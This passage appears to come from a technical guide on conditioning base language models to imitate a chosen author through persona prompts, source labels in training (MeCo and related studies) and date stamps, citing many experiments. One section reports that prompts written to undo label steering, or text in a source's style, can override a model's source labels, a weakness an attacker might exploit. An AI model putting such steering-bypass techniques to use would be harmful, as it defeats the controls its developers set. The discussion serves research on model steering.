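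One remedy is to write as little as possible, because short texts contain less evidence of who wrote them. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 4 out of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 out of 30 over 4,000 words. A title, a byline and one plain sentence may therefore contain less evidence against the named author than a carefully composed page would. The other remedy is to use the author's own sentences, preferably from a little-known text, since a model may recite a famous one. The safe database function in the Copilot experiment similarly served as a sample of the kind of work wanted.

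If a prompt names a real person as the author, the model's output is still a document she did not write. Anyone who passes the text on should remove her byline, which is no longer needed once the text exists.

### Describing an author instead of naming one

A prompt can also describe its author, for example as "an epidemiologist with twenty years' experience in dental public health". This avoids the problem of obscure names, since the training data includes writing by many epidemiologists, even if the model can't identify any of them individually. But such descriptions are rare in journal articles and common in press releases, conference programmes and advertisements for supplements. The phrase could easily be more frequent among the rivals than among target authors, which would lower the target share.

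A description is also too short to pick out one person. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out that a few traits fit a huge variety of people. Two runs from the same description can therefore produce epidemiologists who both fit it but have conflicting opinions. If one run reveals something new about the author, such as a distrust of observational studies, that fact has to stay in the prompt for later runs to be consistent with it.

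Kang and colleagues recommend specifying the person to imitate with a long life story or samples of what the person has said. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. The base models assigned real human replies about the same probability as their own, while the post-trained models assigned human replies a much lower probability than their own. Telling a chatbot to play a person is thus a weak substitute for having a base model continue the person's words. These results come from conversations, however, rather than research writing. The base models also sometimes wandered off the subject, so Kang and colleagues had the base model produce several candidate replies and a post-trained model choose among them without rewriting any. This gave the best results overall. A prompt writer could use the same method to discard continuations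 that no longer sound like the intended author.

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) also uses base models to write the life stories, because post-trained models gave short, evasive ones. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the stories into long interviews, on the hypothesis that more detail ties the model more firmly to one person. Scientists may tell their life stories in interviews or memoirs, but rarely at the top of a research paper. Placing an earlier article by the same invented author before the new one would supply detail in a form found in real collections.

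Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, ran a larger experiment with biographies, using literary fiction. GPT-5, a post-trained model, wrote sketches of about 100 words, each describing an imaginary novelist who resembled a real one. One, who resembled Ian McEwan, was born in Portsmouth in 1950 and made his name in the mid-1970s with psychologically intense short stories. GPT-5 then wrote 2,300 opening chapters, each with a randomly chosen biography in the prompt. For comparison, Wilkens used a one-line request to ask five post-trained models for a first chapter. The results below compare only chapters by GPT-5.

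Wilkens measured how alike two texts are by converting each into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, then computing the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 for identical lists. Among chapters meant to resemble prize-listed novels, the average similarity was 0.682 with the one-line request and 0.580 with the biographies. The real novels scored 0.635, so the chapters with biographies were more varied than they were. With the biographies, the chapters' similarity to the real novels rose from 0.525 to 0.541, and for mysteries it rose more, from 0.486 to 0.564.

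The added variety cannot be credited to the biographies alone, because the longer prompts also told the model to write as an expert novelist, to plan the chapter first and to be original, and some named a year. Wilkens did not test these parts separately. Chapters that happened to share a biography had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.682 for the one-line request, which suggests that each biography narrowed the output and that the variety came from using 233 of them. That narrowing would help someone who wants one particular author, but part of it may be in the subject matter, if a novelist from a naval town keeps writing about the sea. Chapters were only very slightly more alike when another model could guess the real novelist behind the biography, so recognising a famous figure seems to have added little to the description.

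### Do expert personas make answers more accurate?

Recent experiments with post-trained models give little evidence that adding credentials to a prompt makes claims more accurate, which prompt writers usually want as well as an expert tone. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, told six models to act as various kinds of expert. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 with a brief one and 66.3 with a long one. One model correctly calculated the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematician. On open-ended tasks graded by a language model, personas raised scores for information extraction and science questions but lowered them for coding.

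Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. The models trained most to follow such prompts lost the most accuracy, which supports this explanation. A base model has had no such training, so it may not lose accuracy in the same way. (Hu and colleagues use "base model" to mean a post-trained model without a persona.) No one seems to have published a comparable accuracy test of expert personas on base models.

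The "Professor Smith" preface that Andreas discusses made answers on TruthfulQA more truthful. This may be because a model that has learned both the popular mistake and the right answer gives the right one more often when it predicts a more careful speaker. Ordinary exam questions may not involve a popular mistake, and naming a professor cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Credentials should therefore help most on subjects where experts and the public disagree.

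Expert personas reliably change how an answer reads. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 questions, using 38 expert roles. The roles made answers seem more expert but less clear, with only small differences in overall quality. They did best on medical and psychological advice, while plain prompts were often better for explaining concepts.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found that persona conditioning deepened the expert content of answers across eight models, even after controlling for length. But the models followed strict instructions 17 to 30 percentage points less often and made more unsupported claims about specific real-world facts. In a research report, these would be named cohorts, sample sizes and earlier studies, details that readers expect from an expert and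 seldom check.

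## Training on documents labelled by source

A name or credential in a prompt carries only the meaning it had in the training documents, where anyone could have written it. Developers can get more control by labelling every document with its source, such as a web address, before training. The model then learns what text from each source is like.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the training documents include 500 articles from a medical journal's website. Web pages rarely print their own address at the top, so without labels the journal's address might appear at the top of only 10 of its own articles, but also at the top of 990 blog posts, link lists and forum threads. A base model trained on these documents and prompted with the address would write a journal article about 1 percent of the time. If the developer instead puts each document's address on a line before it, in a format that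 appears nowhere else, the journal's address line precedes all 500 articles and nothing else, so a model prompted with that line will almost certainly write a journal article.

A label changes the second factor in the mixture formula, the probability of each author. It identifies only the source, which usually has many authors. If target authors wrote 400 of the journal's 500 articles, the label alone gives a target share of 80 percent, and only further cues can raise it. The best label is the address of a site that has enough documents for the model to learn from and where nearly everyone writes carefully and sincerely.

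CTRL, a language model from 2019, was trained on documents that each began with a code, such as the source's domain name, so that users could choose a kind of text by typing its code. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues labelled training text by how well it matched human preferences and then prompted for the preferred kind, which reduced undesirable output.

### How MeCo works

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested web addresses as labels on modern training data. Their method, MeCo (short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown"), has four steps:

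1. Take the domain name from each document's web address. For Wikipedia's page on Bill Gates, this is en.wikipedia.org.
2. Put the line "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before the document, followed by a blank line.
3. Train on these labelled documents for the first 90 percent of training, adjusting the model only on its predictions of the document's own tokens. In early experiments, training it to predict the label as well slightly lowered its test scores.
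4. Train on ordinary documents without labels for the last 10 percent, so that the model also works without an address.

MeCo's last step, training without labels, makes a large difference when the prompt contains no address. Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text and averaged their scores on ten multiple-choice tests. With no address in the prompt, the ordinary model scored 55.7, MeCo scored 56.7, and a model that saw labels throughout training scored 50.3.

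An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so training with labels took a third less data. However, MeCo was very slightly worse than the ordinary model at predicting unlabelled text.

### Adding an address to the prompt

Gao and colleagues tested whether training with labels makes a web address in the prompt more effective. They chose a fitting address for each of the ten tests and put it at the start of the prompt. The ordinary model's average score rose from 55.7 to 55.8, and MeCo's rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The addresses therefore helped more after labelled training, but only by 0.4 points.

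The MeCo paper trained each model once. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, it repeated the last 10 percent of the ordinary model's training on different documents, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This estimate leaves out variation from the first 90 percent, and the paper did not repeat any of MeCo's training. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, a fitting address raised the ordinary model's score by 1.9 points and MeCo's by 1.6, so training on labelled documents did not make the address more helpful on that test.

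Effects were larger when the prompt contained no worked examples ("zero-shot"). Gao and colleagues compared two real addresses on MeCo, a trivia site and an anonymous message board known for offensive posts:

| Test | No address | factmonster.com | boards.4chan.org |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 52.4 | 47.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 69.6 | 70.7 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.2 | 45.7 | 41.1 |

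With 1,000 questions, each CommonsenseQA score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rise of 6.2 points is probably real, while the fall of 1.1 could be chance. But a trivia site is full of quiz questions, so its address may have helped by indicating a quiz rather than a more careful author. Gao and colleagues report no zero-shot scores for the ordinary model with these addresses, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from labelled training.

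Their test of offensive language bears more directly on who seems to be writing. They generated 4,096 short texts from each model, with and without Wikipedia's address in the prompt, and scored them with an automatic classifier. The address made both models' output less toxic, especially MeCo's. This is decent evidence that a label learned in training changes how a model writes free prose, although politeness is a small part of what makes a researcher careful.

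### Invented addresses

Gao and colleagues made up many of the fitting addresses. For OpenBookQA, for example, they used factquizmaster.com, which is not a real site. They did not try out different addresses and keep the ones that worked.

The model can't have learned anything about a site that doesn't exist. If the half-point gain is real, the address must work partly through its wording, with "fact" and "quiz" suggesting a certain kind of page. An invented journal address would probably also produce text that looks like a journal article. A label in a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is drawing on text from that source, and a fluent response to an address doesn't prove that the training documents included that site.

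One remedy might be to replace each address with a meaningless code. Gao and colleagues trained a model with random strings in place of addresses, and it scored 56.7, the same as MeCo. The benefit to training therefore seems to come from marking which documents belong together. A model trained this way could learn about a source only from the documents labelled with its code, and an invented code would give it no information. But they report only the average test score for this model, so we don't know how well such codes steer its writing.

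Another precaution is to check how many documents have a label before relying on it. Wikipedia was the most common source in Gao and colleagues' main collection, but it supplied only 0.26 percent of the documents. The 50 most common sites included Urban Dictionary and a fan fiction archive but no academic journal. The closest to research writing was a forum for professional mathematicians, with 0.06 percent of the documents.

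### Why labelled training can hurt short prompts

A model that is usually told the source gets less practice at inferring it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa et al., 2025) measured this drawback with artificial languages, where the source of every document is known.

They generated documents from 32 related grammars. Each grammar resulted from five choices between two sets of rules, and each label told the model the outcome of one choice. One model trained without labels. The others saw one, three or all five labels on half of their documents and blanks on the rest. Higuchi and colleagues then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled document and counted how often it completed the document grammatically:

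| Labels in training | First 5 tokens given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Probes on the models' internal states showed a similar pattern. After five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels contained almost no usable information about which grammar was in use. After 50 to 100 tokens, most of the gap had closed.

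Higuchi and colleagues explain the result with the mixture formula, with sources in place of authors. Labels make it easier to learn how each source continues a text, because they identify the source during training. But for the same reason, training on labelled documents doesn't teach the model to infer the source from the text. A long prompt makes the source obvious, so the model still benefits from having learned each source better. With a short prompt, poor inference of the source outweighs that benefit.

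All four models predicted the next token about equally well at every position tested. That doesn't fit this explanation easily, because some of them supposedly couldn't identify the source at the fifth position. A developer who tracked only next-token prediction, the usual measure of training progress, would have missed the problem.

This complicates the earlier advice to keep a prompt's opening short. A title, a byline and one plain sentence may be enough for an ordinary base model. They may also be enough for a model trained on labelled documents if the label comes first, but without the label that model may need a longer opening to infer the right source. The failure should be milder in real prose, because five words of English usually give more evidence about their source than five tokens of an artificial language.

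### Choosing a type of label

Two studies with the same basic set-up compared kinds of label on real web pages. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They labelled 90 percent of the text throughout training, with no separate final phase. Labelling pages with their full web addresses helped. Labelling them with a rounded quality score did not, nor did labelling them with a topic and a format, each chosen from a list of 24.

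Their model trained with addresses also fits the pattern Higuchi and colleagues found. With five worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 47.8 on nine tests, against 46.7 for the ordinary model. With no examples, it averaged 46.9 against 46.7, so the shorter prompts removed most of the benefit but did no visible harm. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo itself and found no improvement over ordinary training, possibly because they used different documents and a different testing program.

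In November, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tried more detailed versions of the labels that had failed. Their averages, with five worked examples and no label in the prompt, were:

| Label before each training document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from fixed lists | 46.7 |
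| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |

Labels other than addresses therefore also speed up training if they are detailed enough, contrary to the May study's conclusion. In both studies, though, adding a quality score to the address gave no lasting benefit.

For conditioning on an author, the domain name alone is a cleaner cue than the full web address, because the rest of the address often summarises the page. The November study found that the model could copy words from that part. A full address reveals the topic as well as the source, which would inflate the scores of real documents in the same way a medical journal's name does.

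These tests measure how efficiently a model learns, and a label that helps with that may not be the best one for choosing an author. Quality scores, topics and formats all come from programs that read the text. The quality score, for instance, estimates how educational a language model would rate the page. If an imitator's fake study reads exactly like a real one, both get the same score. A page's address comes from outside the text, so it can provide information that the text doesn't, such as whether the page got past a particular journal's editors.

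### Turning up the effect of a label

In the May study, Fan and colleagues also generated text with labels in the prompt. They compared two ways of using them. One was simply to put the label first. The other exaggerated its effect:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

The model computes this score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary labelled prediction, and higher values push the text further toward the label. GPT-4o rated short continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

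Putting the label first did not, by itself, consistently give models trained with labels an advantage over ordinary models. On history prompts, a topic-and-format label lowered the label-trained model's rating from 5.35 to 5.23 but raised the ordinary model's from 5.19 to 5.95. With γ at 1.5, the label-trained models scored higher than the ordinary ones in five of six comparisons. On health prompts with a topic-and-format label, for example, the label-trained model scored 9.07 and the ordinary model 7.66.

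Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the exaggerated scores no longer predict what any real author would write. They gave a model the label of a personal fashion blog and the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". With γ at 2, the model's explanation was "his taste in makeup", and at 4 it was his jewellery. Given a medical news site's address and the words "Paris is known for", a model wrote that insulin and X-rays were discovered there, though they were discovered in Toronto and Würzburg. A label for a serious source can thus produce the source's subject matter and confident tone without its accuracy. For imitating a careful researcher, it is therefore better to keep γ at or near 1, because exaggerating the label is likely to add outward signs of care without making the work more careful.

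### Placing labels and learning to predict them

A label at the start of a document can influence every word that follows. MeCo puts the document's web address there but doesn't train the model to predict it, so the training doesn't specifically teach the model which address belongs to a given text. Asking a MeCo-trained model for the address of an unlabelled page would probably be as unreliable as the author probes described earlier.

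In the November study, Fan and colleagues also put labels at the end of documents and trained the model to predict them. The best of these models, whose labels described topic and format in free wording, averaged 47.3 and needed about 20 percent less data than ordinary training. Another model was trained with two-digit quality scores as labels. Given a document and the marker that opens a label, it predicted the score very accurately. If the labels named sources instead, a prompt writer could use the same method to read the probability of each source after a prompt's opening, and see how changing the opening affects it.

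However, labels at the end can't steer the text before them. Hubinger and colleagues proposed placing tags at random positions. A tag near the start would steer most of the document, and a later one would test what the model has inferred. Training the model to predict these tags may hurt performance, as it slightly lowered scores in MeCo's early experiments. None of the label experiments described here tried random positions.

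### Using only genuine labels in training

A label is evidence of a document's source, but someone can fake it or attach it to the wrong document. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise developers to commit to making every label as genuine as they can, and to make this commitment obvious to the model. Otherwise, an accurate predictor has to allow for the possibility that a label is false.

Even a low rate of wrong labels can matter when a prompt's opening is unusual for the labelled source. Suppose 1 percent of the documents under a journal's label come from elsewhere, so the odds that a label is correct are 99 to 1. A prompt writer adds an opening drafted with a chatbot, which is 200 times as probable in the mislabelled documents as in the correctly labelled ones. The odds fall to 99 to 200, so the probability that the document came from the journal drops to 33 percent. If only 1 label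 in 10,000 were wrong, that probability would still be 98 percent.

A developer could easily mislabel training documents by having a chatbot rewrite them and keeping the original addresses. AI-written text would then carry a human source's label, and the model would learn that the label can apply to both human and AI writing.

Nearly every useful prompt contains a false label, since it attributes to a journal an article the journal never published. Hubinger and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as no false labels appear in training, because the model should learn only how the training documents were collected. They note that if the model has instead learned to predict any text that resembles its training data, wherever it comes from, it may also account for the possibility that a prompt's label is false. If the generated text is later used for training, it should not keep the false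 label.

### Keeping labels separate from the text

A source label in the prompt is ordinary text, and later text can outweigh it. A document could even contain its own line reading "URL: reddit.com". *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. If the model has to infer the source from the text so far, whoever writes that text controls the inference, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit could make everything after them more like Reddit.

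Castillo and colleagues fed the labels through a separate channel. One part of the network reads the labels and passes information to the part that predicts text, but receives none back. They also spliced the training text so that the preceding words were a poorer guide to what came next, which made the model rely more on the labels. In tests with prompts written to undo the steering, this channel generally remained more effective than instructions in the prompt.

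The labels are based on 844 groups of features, such as a topic or a style, that another language model detects in each passage, rather than on source names. Like quality scores, they are therefore weak at telling a researcher from a good imitator. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to train without repetition would take about half as much computing as the training itself, whereas web addresses already come with the documents.

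The separation between labels and text also does not fully hold while the model generates text. After each passage, the model predicts the labels for the next one from what it has just written, and a user steers it by blending in other labels. The text therefore still affects the labels indirectly, and Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this. Sending a fixed source label through a separate channel would avoid the problem and might also keep a long continuation from drifting towards other sources, but they did not test this.

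### Do source labels change who seems to be writing?

These experiments measured test scores, toxicity, grammatical accuracy, ratings of short continuations and the strength of chosen features. None measured whether a label changes who appears to have written the generated text. In the May study, Fan and colleagues list the author's identity among the information that developers usually discard before training, but none of the studies used it as a label.

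The closest result comes from a probe in the November study. Fan and colleagues gave the models 2,157 unlabelled *Guardian* articles by 13 authors and trained classifiers to identify each article's author from the models' internal states. At a middle layer, the classifiers did best on models trained with full addresses or with topics and formats in free wording, and worst on the ordinary model, so labelled training seems to help a model represent differences between writers. But the task was easy enough for classifiers on later layers to get every article right, and authors who keep to their own subjects can be recognised by topic alone. A difference that a probe can find may also have little effect on what the model writes, as with Laubrock's base models.

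The byline-swapping test described earlier, with two journals' addresses in place of names, could answer part of the question. If labelled training works as intended, the sum S should be clearly larger in a model trained with labels than in an ordinary one. Blind labelling of generated articles would then show whether their authors seem careful as well as typical of the journal.

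## Date stamps

A date stamp shows when a document was written. It can be a publication date under the title, a journal's "Received 4 March 2015", or a field in a source label. Prompt writers use a past date, such as 2015, to try to rule out AI authors and later ideas. They use a future date, such as 2050, in the hope of getting research more advanced than any that exists today.

### How much text AI systems write

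Very little text on the web came from language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the share since then by running AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and correcting for the detectors' error rates. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6 percent on the few hundred domains at the centre of the web's network of links and 27.5 percent on the least connected ones.

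These figures cover every page in a crawl, including pages many years old. A date stamp selects pages from a single year, and the AI share among pages written in 2026 is presumably well above 24 percent.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives the highest estimates of chatbot use in research papers. Holzwarth and colleagues searched 1.2 million open-access papers for words that chatbots favour. For example, half of the abstracts from December 2025 contain the word "these", 17 points more than the 33 percent predicted by the trend from 2018 to 2022. Since 33 percent would have contained the word anyway, the extra 17 points come from the other 67 percent, so chatbots must have helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent, of all abstracts. They repeated this calculation with larger sets of words and took the highest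 reliable result as their estimate. In simulations with a known answer, the method was off by less than 2 points.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* gives lower figures for computer science, based on an AI detector:

| Papers with signs of AI writing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, in any main section | 19% | 52% | 77% |
| Biomedical papers, in the abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% |
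| Computer science reviews | 7.4% | – | 43.3% |
| Other computer science papers | 2.7% | – | 23.3% |

By December 2025, the share for whole biomedical papers had reached 89 percent. A second method in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) gives 2025 figures of 28.2 percent for computer science reviews and 18.9 percent for other computer science papers.

The estimates for 2024 disagree widely. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compares earlier studies and puts the share at about 10 percent of papers across all fields, far below the 52 percent in the table. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that methods which count only the excess (the 17 points in the example above) systematically underestimate the share. Their own figure covers only one field and includes any paper whose writers used a chatbot on even one section. It also assumes that human vocabulary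 kept to its earlier trend, which becomes less plausible as people pick up words that chatbots use often.

All the biomedical figures measure AI assistance. A researcher who had a chatbot polish her discussion section still did the study, and the ideas may be entirely hers. But a base model learns from the polished prose, so a 2025 date makes chatbot-polished prose more likely even when the implied author is a real researcher.

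### What a past date is worth

In the made-up fluoride example, AI systems wrote 20 percent of the documents on the topic and 23 percent of those with both an ethics line and a confidence interval. Suppose a date of 2015 removes every AI system and leaves the proportions of the other authors unchanged. With no other cue, the date raises the target share from 2 to 2.5 percent, a gain of 0.3 bits. With both cues already in the prompt, it raises the share from 55 to 71 percent, a gain of 1 bit. A past date therefore helps most in a prompt that has already made careless humans and marketers unlikely. It does not remove human imitators, whose share in the prompt with both cues rises from 17 to 22 percent.

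Real dates are less reliable than this, because website owners revise old pages and keep the original date. Desai and colleagues had to exclude some supposedly human web texts from before 2022 because somebody had appended AI-written summaries to them. Some models also give more weight to a text's wording than to its date. When Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, three strong chatbots changed their verdicts on who wrote the documents no more than they did on a rerun of the same prompt. If an opening reads like a chatbot's prose, an old date probably won't make a base model treat it as human writing.

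### Dates in the future

Hubinger and colleagues considered asking a model for "what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050". The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss AI alignment. The model could forecast how the field might develop and what people would then write, or it could produce a present-day text labeled as coming from 2050.

The mixture formula supports the second reading. Every training document dated 2050 came from somebody writing before the training cutoff, such as a novelist, a consultant inventing scenarios or a person who mistyped the year. A model that matches its training documents will write as those people do, and it would have to go beyond the documents to forecast. Hubinger and colleagues think this is possible, because the documents come from many years and the model can't determine for certain when the collection stopped. But their best guess was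 that the models of the time mostly wrote from the standpoint of the present. For example, OpenAI's models tended to use "today" for the actual present, even in text supposedly from a later year.

They also gave text-davinci-002 excerpts from newspaper articles under various dates and asked whether they were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted under earlier dates, even when nothing obvious in the article tied it to a year. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of the Democrats' success in midterm elections when it was dated to years without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July.

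These answers fit the idea that the model treats future text as fiction, which Hubinger and colleagues say they "weakly believe", but they fit almost as well with the model being poor at checking dates. The paper gives no counts. Like the byline transcript, the test provides little evidence about base models, since it used the same post-trained model. An earlier version of the paper included an example in which a future date seemed to improve an essay on solving AI alignment. After these tests, Hubinger and colleagues replaced it with the "ARC Technical Report" example because the effect was not clearly real.

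A past date stamp excludes AI authors, but a future one would bring them back if the model forecasts accurately. If the AI share of web pages kept growing by 8.1 points a year, it would pass half in late 2029. A model that accurately predicted a page from 2035 would then probably be predicting what an AI system will write.

### The year a model implies and the year it states

Either kind of date works only if the model writes as though it were that year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured in two ways which year a model treats as the present.

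The first uses verb tense. They gave the model the words "In 1960 there", then the same words with other years, and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The implied current year is the first year for which the past tense is less likely than the present or future:

implied year = first y for which p(was, were | "In y there") < p(is, are, will | "In y there")

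Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. An older method, based on how well a model predicts dated versions of Wikipedia text, was off by an average of 2.71 years. The implied year also follows the training documents closely. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text for OLMo 2, an open model, and found nearly the same pattern of tenses as in the model's output.

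The second measure is the year the model generates after a prompt such as "Write a story about the current year. Story: The year is". Across ten prompts, the 1-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 generated years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, although its training data ran to 2023. After post-training, it always generated 2023.

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years by writing "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. They used 351 target years from 1900 to 2250 and counted how often each measure matched the target exactly:

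| Model | Stated year matched | Implied year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, ordinary post-training | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B, post-trained with a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

In both versions of OLMo 2 1B, the implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, whatever the target. A model can thus give the year as 1950 and still write "In 1960 there was".

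This prompting test did not include base models, though the 13-model test did. A line in a system prompt is also a different cue from a date on a document. A base model has seen millions of dated documents whose tenses fit the date, and it may have learned more from them than OLMo 2 learned about its system prompt. But the link between a year and its tense comes from pretraining, so a date at the top of the page has to override it in base models too. These results don't show which effect is stronger.

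The answer matters little when the date is recent. If the stamp is 2019 and the training cutoff is 2023, the model can get tenses wrong only when it writes about the years in between, which a paper from 2019 would seldom mention. With a stamp of 1913, it might make that mistake about more than a century of events.

Models make some use of a date to recall facts about a given year, which is a separate matter from tense. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found one or two attention heads in each of three chatbots that help connect a year to facts such as who was president. Switching these heads off lowered the probability of the right answer for a given year by 3 to 9 points but barely affected recall of facts that don't change over time.

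But adding a date to a prompt may leave many of the facts in the output unchanged. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked a model who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, and it gave the same name when they changed the year to 1970 or 2010. When they deleted the year from questions that six models had answered correctly, the models still got more than half of them right.

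### Anachronism under a past date

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether a model can continue an old text in the style of its time. They told GPT-4o, a post-trained model, that a passage came from a book published in, say, 1913, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, which they had trained to date American prose, then estimated when each continuation was written.

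The estimated dates of the real passages peaked in the early twentieth century, while those of GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which would be 0 if they were identical, was 0.310. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples did not help, and the divergence was 0.350. It was 0.006 for a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, and 0.002 for GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning (further training) on about 2,000 passages from the period.

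The dating model probably relied on coarse features of style, so Underwood and colleagues also used expert readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which many writers then blamed on a fungus and doctors now trace to poor nutrition. They turned each passage into a question for the models to answer. One group of readers judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914. Another group saw three models' answers mixed with the real passage and tried to pick out the real one:

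| Source of the answer | Judged plausible | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on period text | 80% | 30% |
| Book from 1905 to 1914 | not tested | 56% |

The readers found the first task very hard and agreed with each other only moderately, so the second task is better evidence. If the fine-tuned answers had been as convincing as the real passages, readers would have picked each equally often. Depending on the model, up to 20 percent of the generated answers also contained remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which no one in 1914 would write.

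Part of this result no longer holds for newer models. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930, each with a description of the date and the kind of author. A dating model placed GPT-4o's answers 79 years too late on average, but those of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, only 4 years too late. GPT-6 Astra's answers still read as pastiche, scoring 24 for authenticity on a scale where genuine period prose would score 100. The models exaggerated the features that seem most foreign today, putting "thees" and "thous" in the wrong places and making women improbably pious. A date can therefore move the style to the right decade without making the author more authentic.

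The descriptions did affect content. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, with the largest drop on passages it had to write itself. But each description combined a date with a nationality, genre or profession, so the date's share of the effect is unknown.

The only clear result for a base model comes from Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931. Its base version wrote, on average, as though the date were 30 years later than the one in the question. Base models often handle questions badly, so a document in the right format might have worked better. But training on text from the right period evidently does not ensure that a model can tell one decade from another.

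In all these tests, models had to write in the style of about a century ago. Writing in the style of 2019 requires a much smaller change, and recent base models were trained on enormous amounts of text from that year, so their continuations should be more convincing. No comparable test covers research papers from the 2010s.

### When the text knows too much

A past date is useful only if nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. Suppose 1,000 training documents on dental health carry a 2015 date. 990 of them really come from 2015, and the other 10 are pages revised later, misdated pages and AI-written imitations. If the prompt's opening mentions the COVID-19 pandemic, it matches none of the 990. The model then puts all the probability on the other 10, whose authors the date was meant to exclude.

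Hubinger and colleagues give a video example of the same problem. A model shown footage that subtly breaks the laws of physics might infer that the footage comes from an animated film. Weak models will miss many contradictions, just as text-davinci-002 missed the midterm elections, but a prompt that relies on the model missing them may stop working with a better model.

The prompt writer may not notice the contradiction either. A statistical method, a piece of software, a disease's current name or a fashionable phrase can all be a few years newer than the date. Taking the opening from a little-known paper published in the right year avoids this.

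More often, the prompt writer wants the later knowledge. A review of water fluoridation dated 2019 can't discuss a trial from 2024, and if the model includes the trial anyway, the report contradicts its own date. Two better options are to keep the 2019 date and have a person add the newer evidence, or to use an honest recent date and look for kinds of text with less AI writing. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that chatbots helped with 68 percent of 255-word passages from discussion sections in December 2025, but only 32 percent of those from methods sections. A prompt dated 2025 might therefore work better if it opens with the methods rather than a discussion of the findings.

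### Building dates into training

Developers can change the training as well as the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues propose training a model on documents in order of date, so that at every stage it has seen only earlier text and has to predict later text. A prompt with a future date would then resemble the model's training task, so it should be more likely to produce a forecast.

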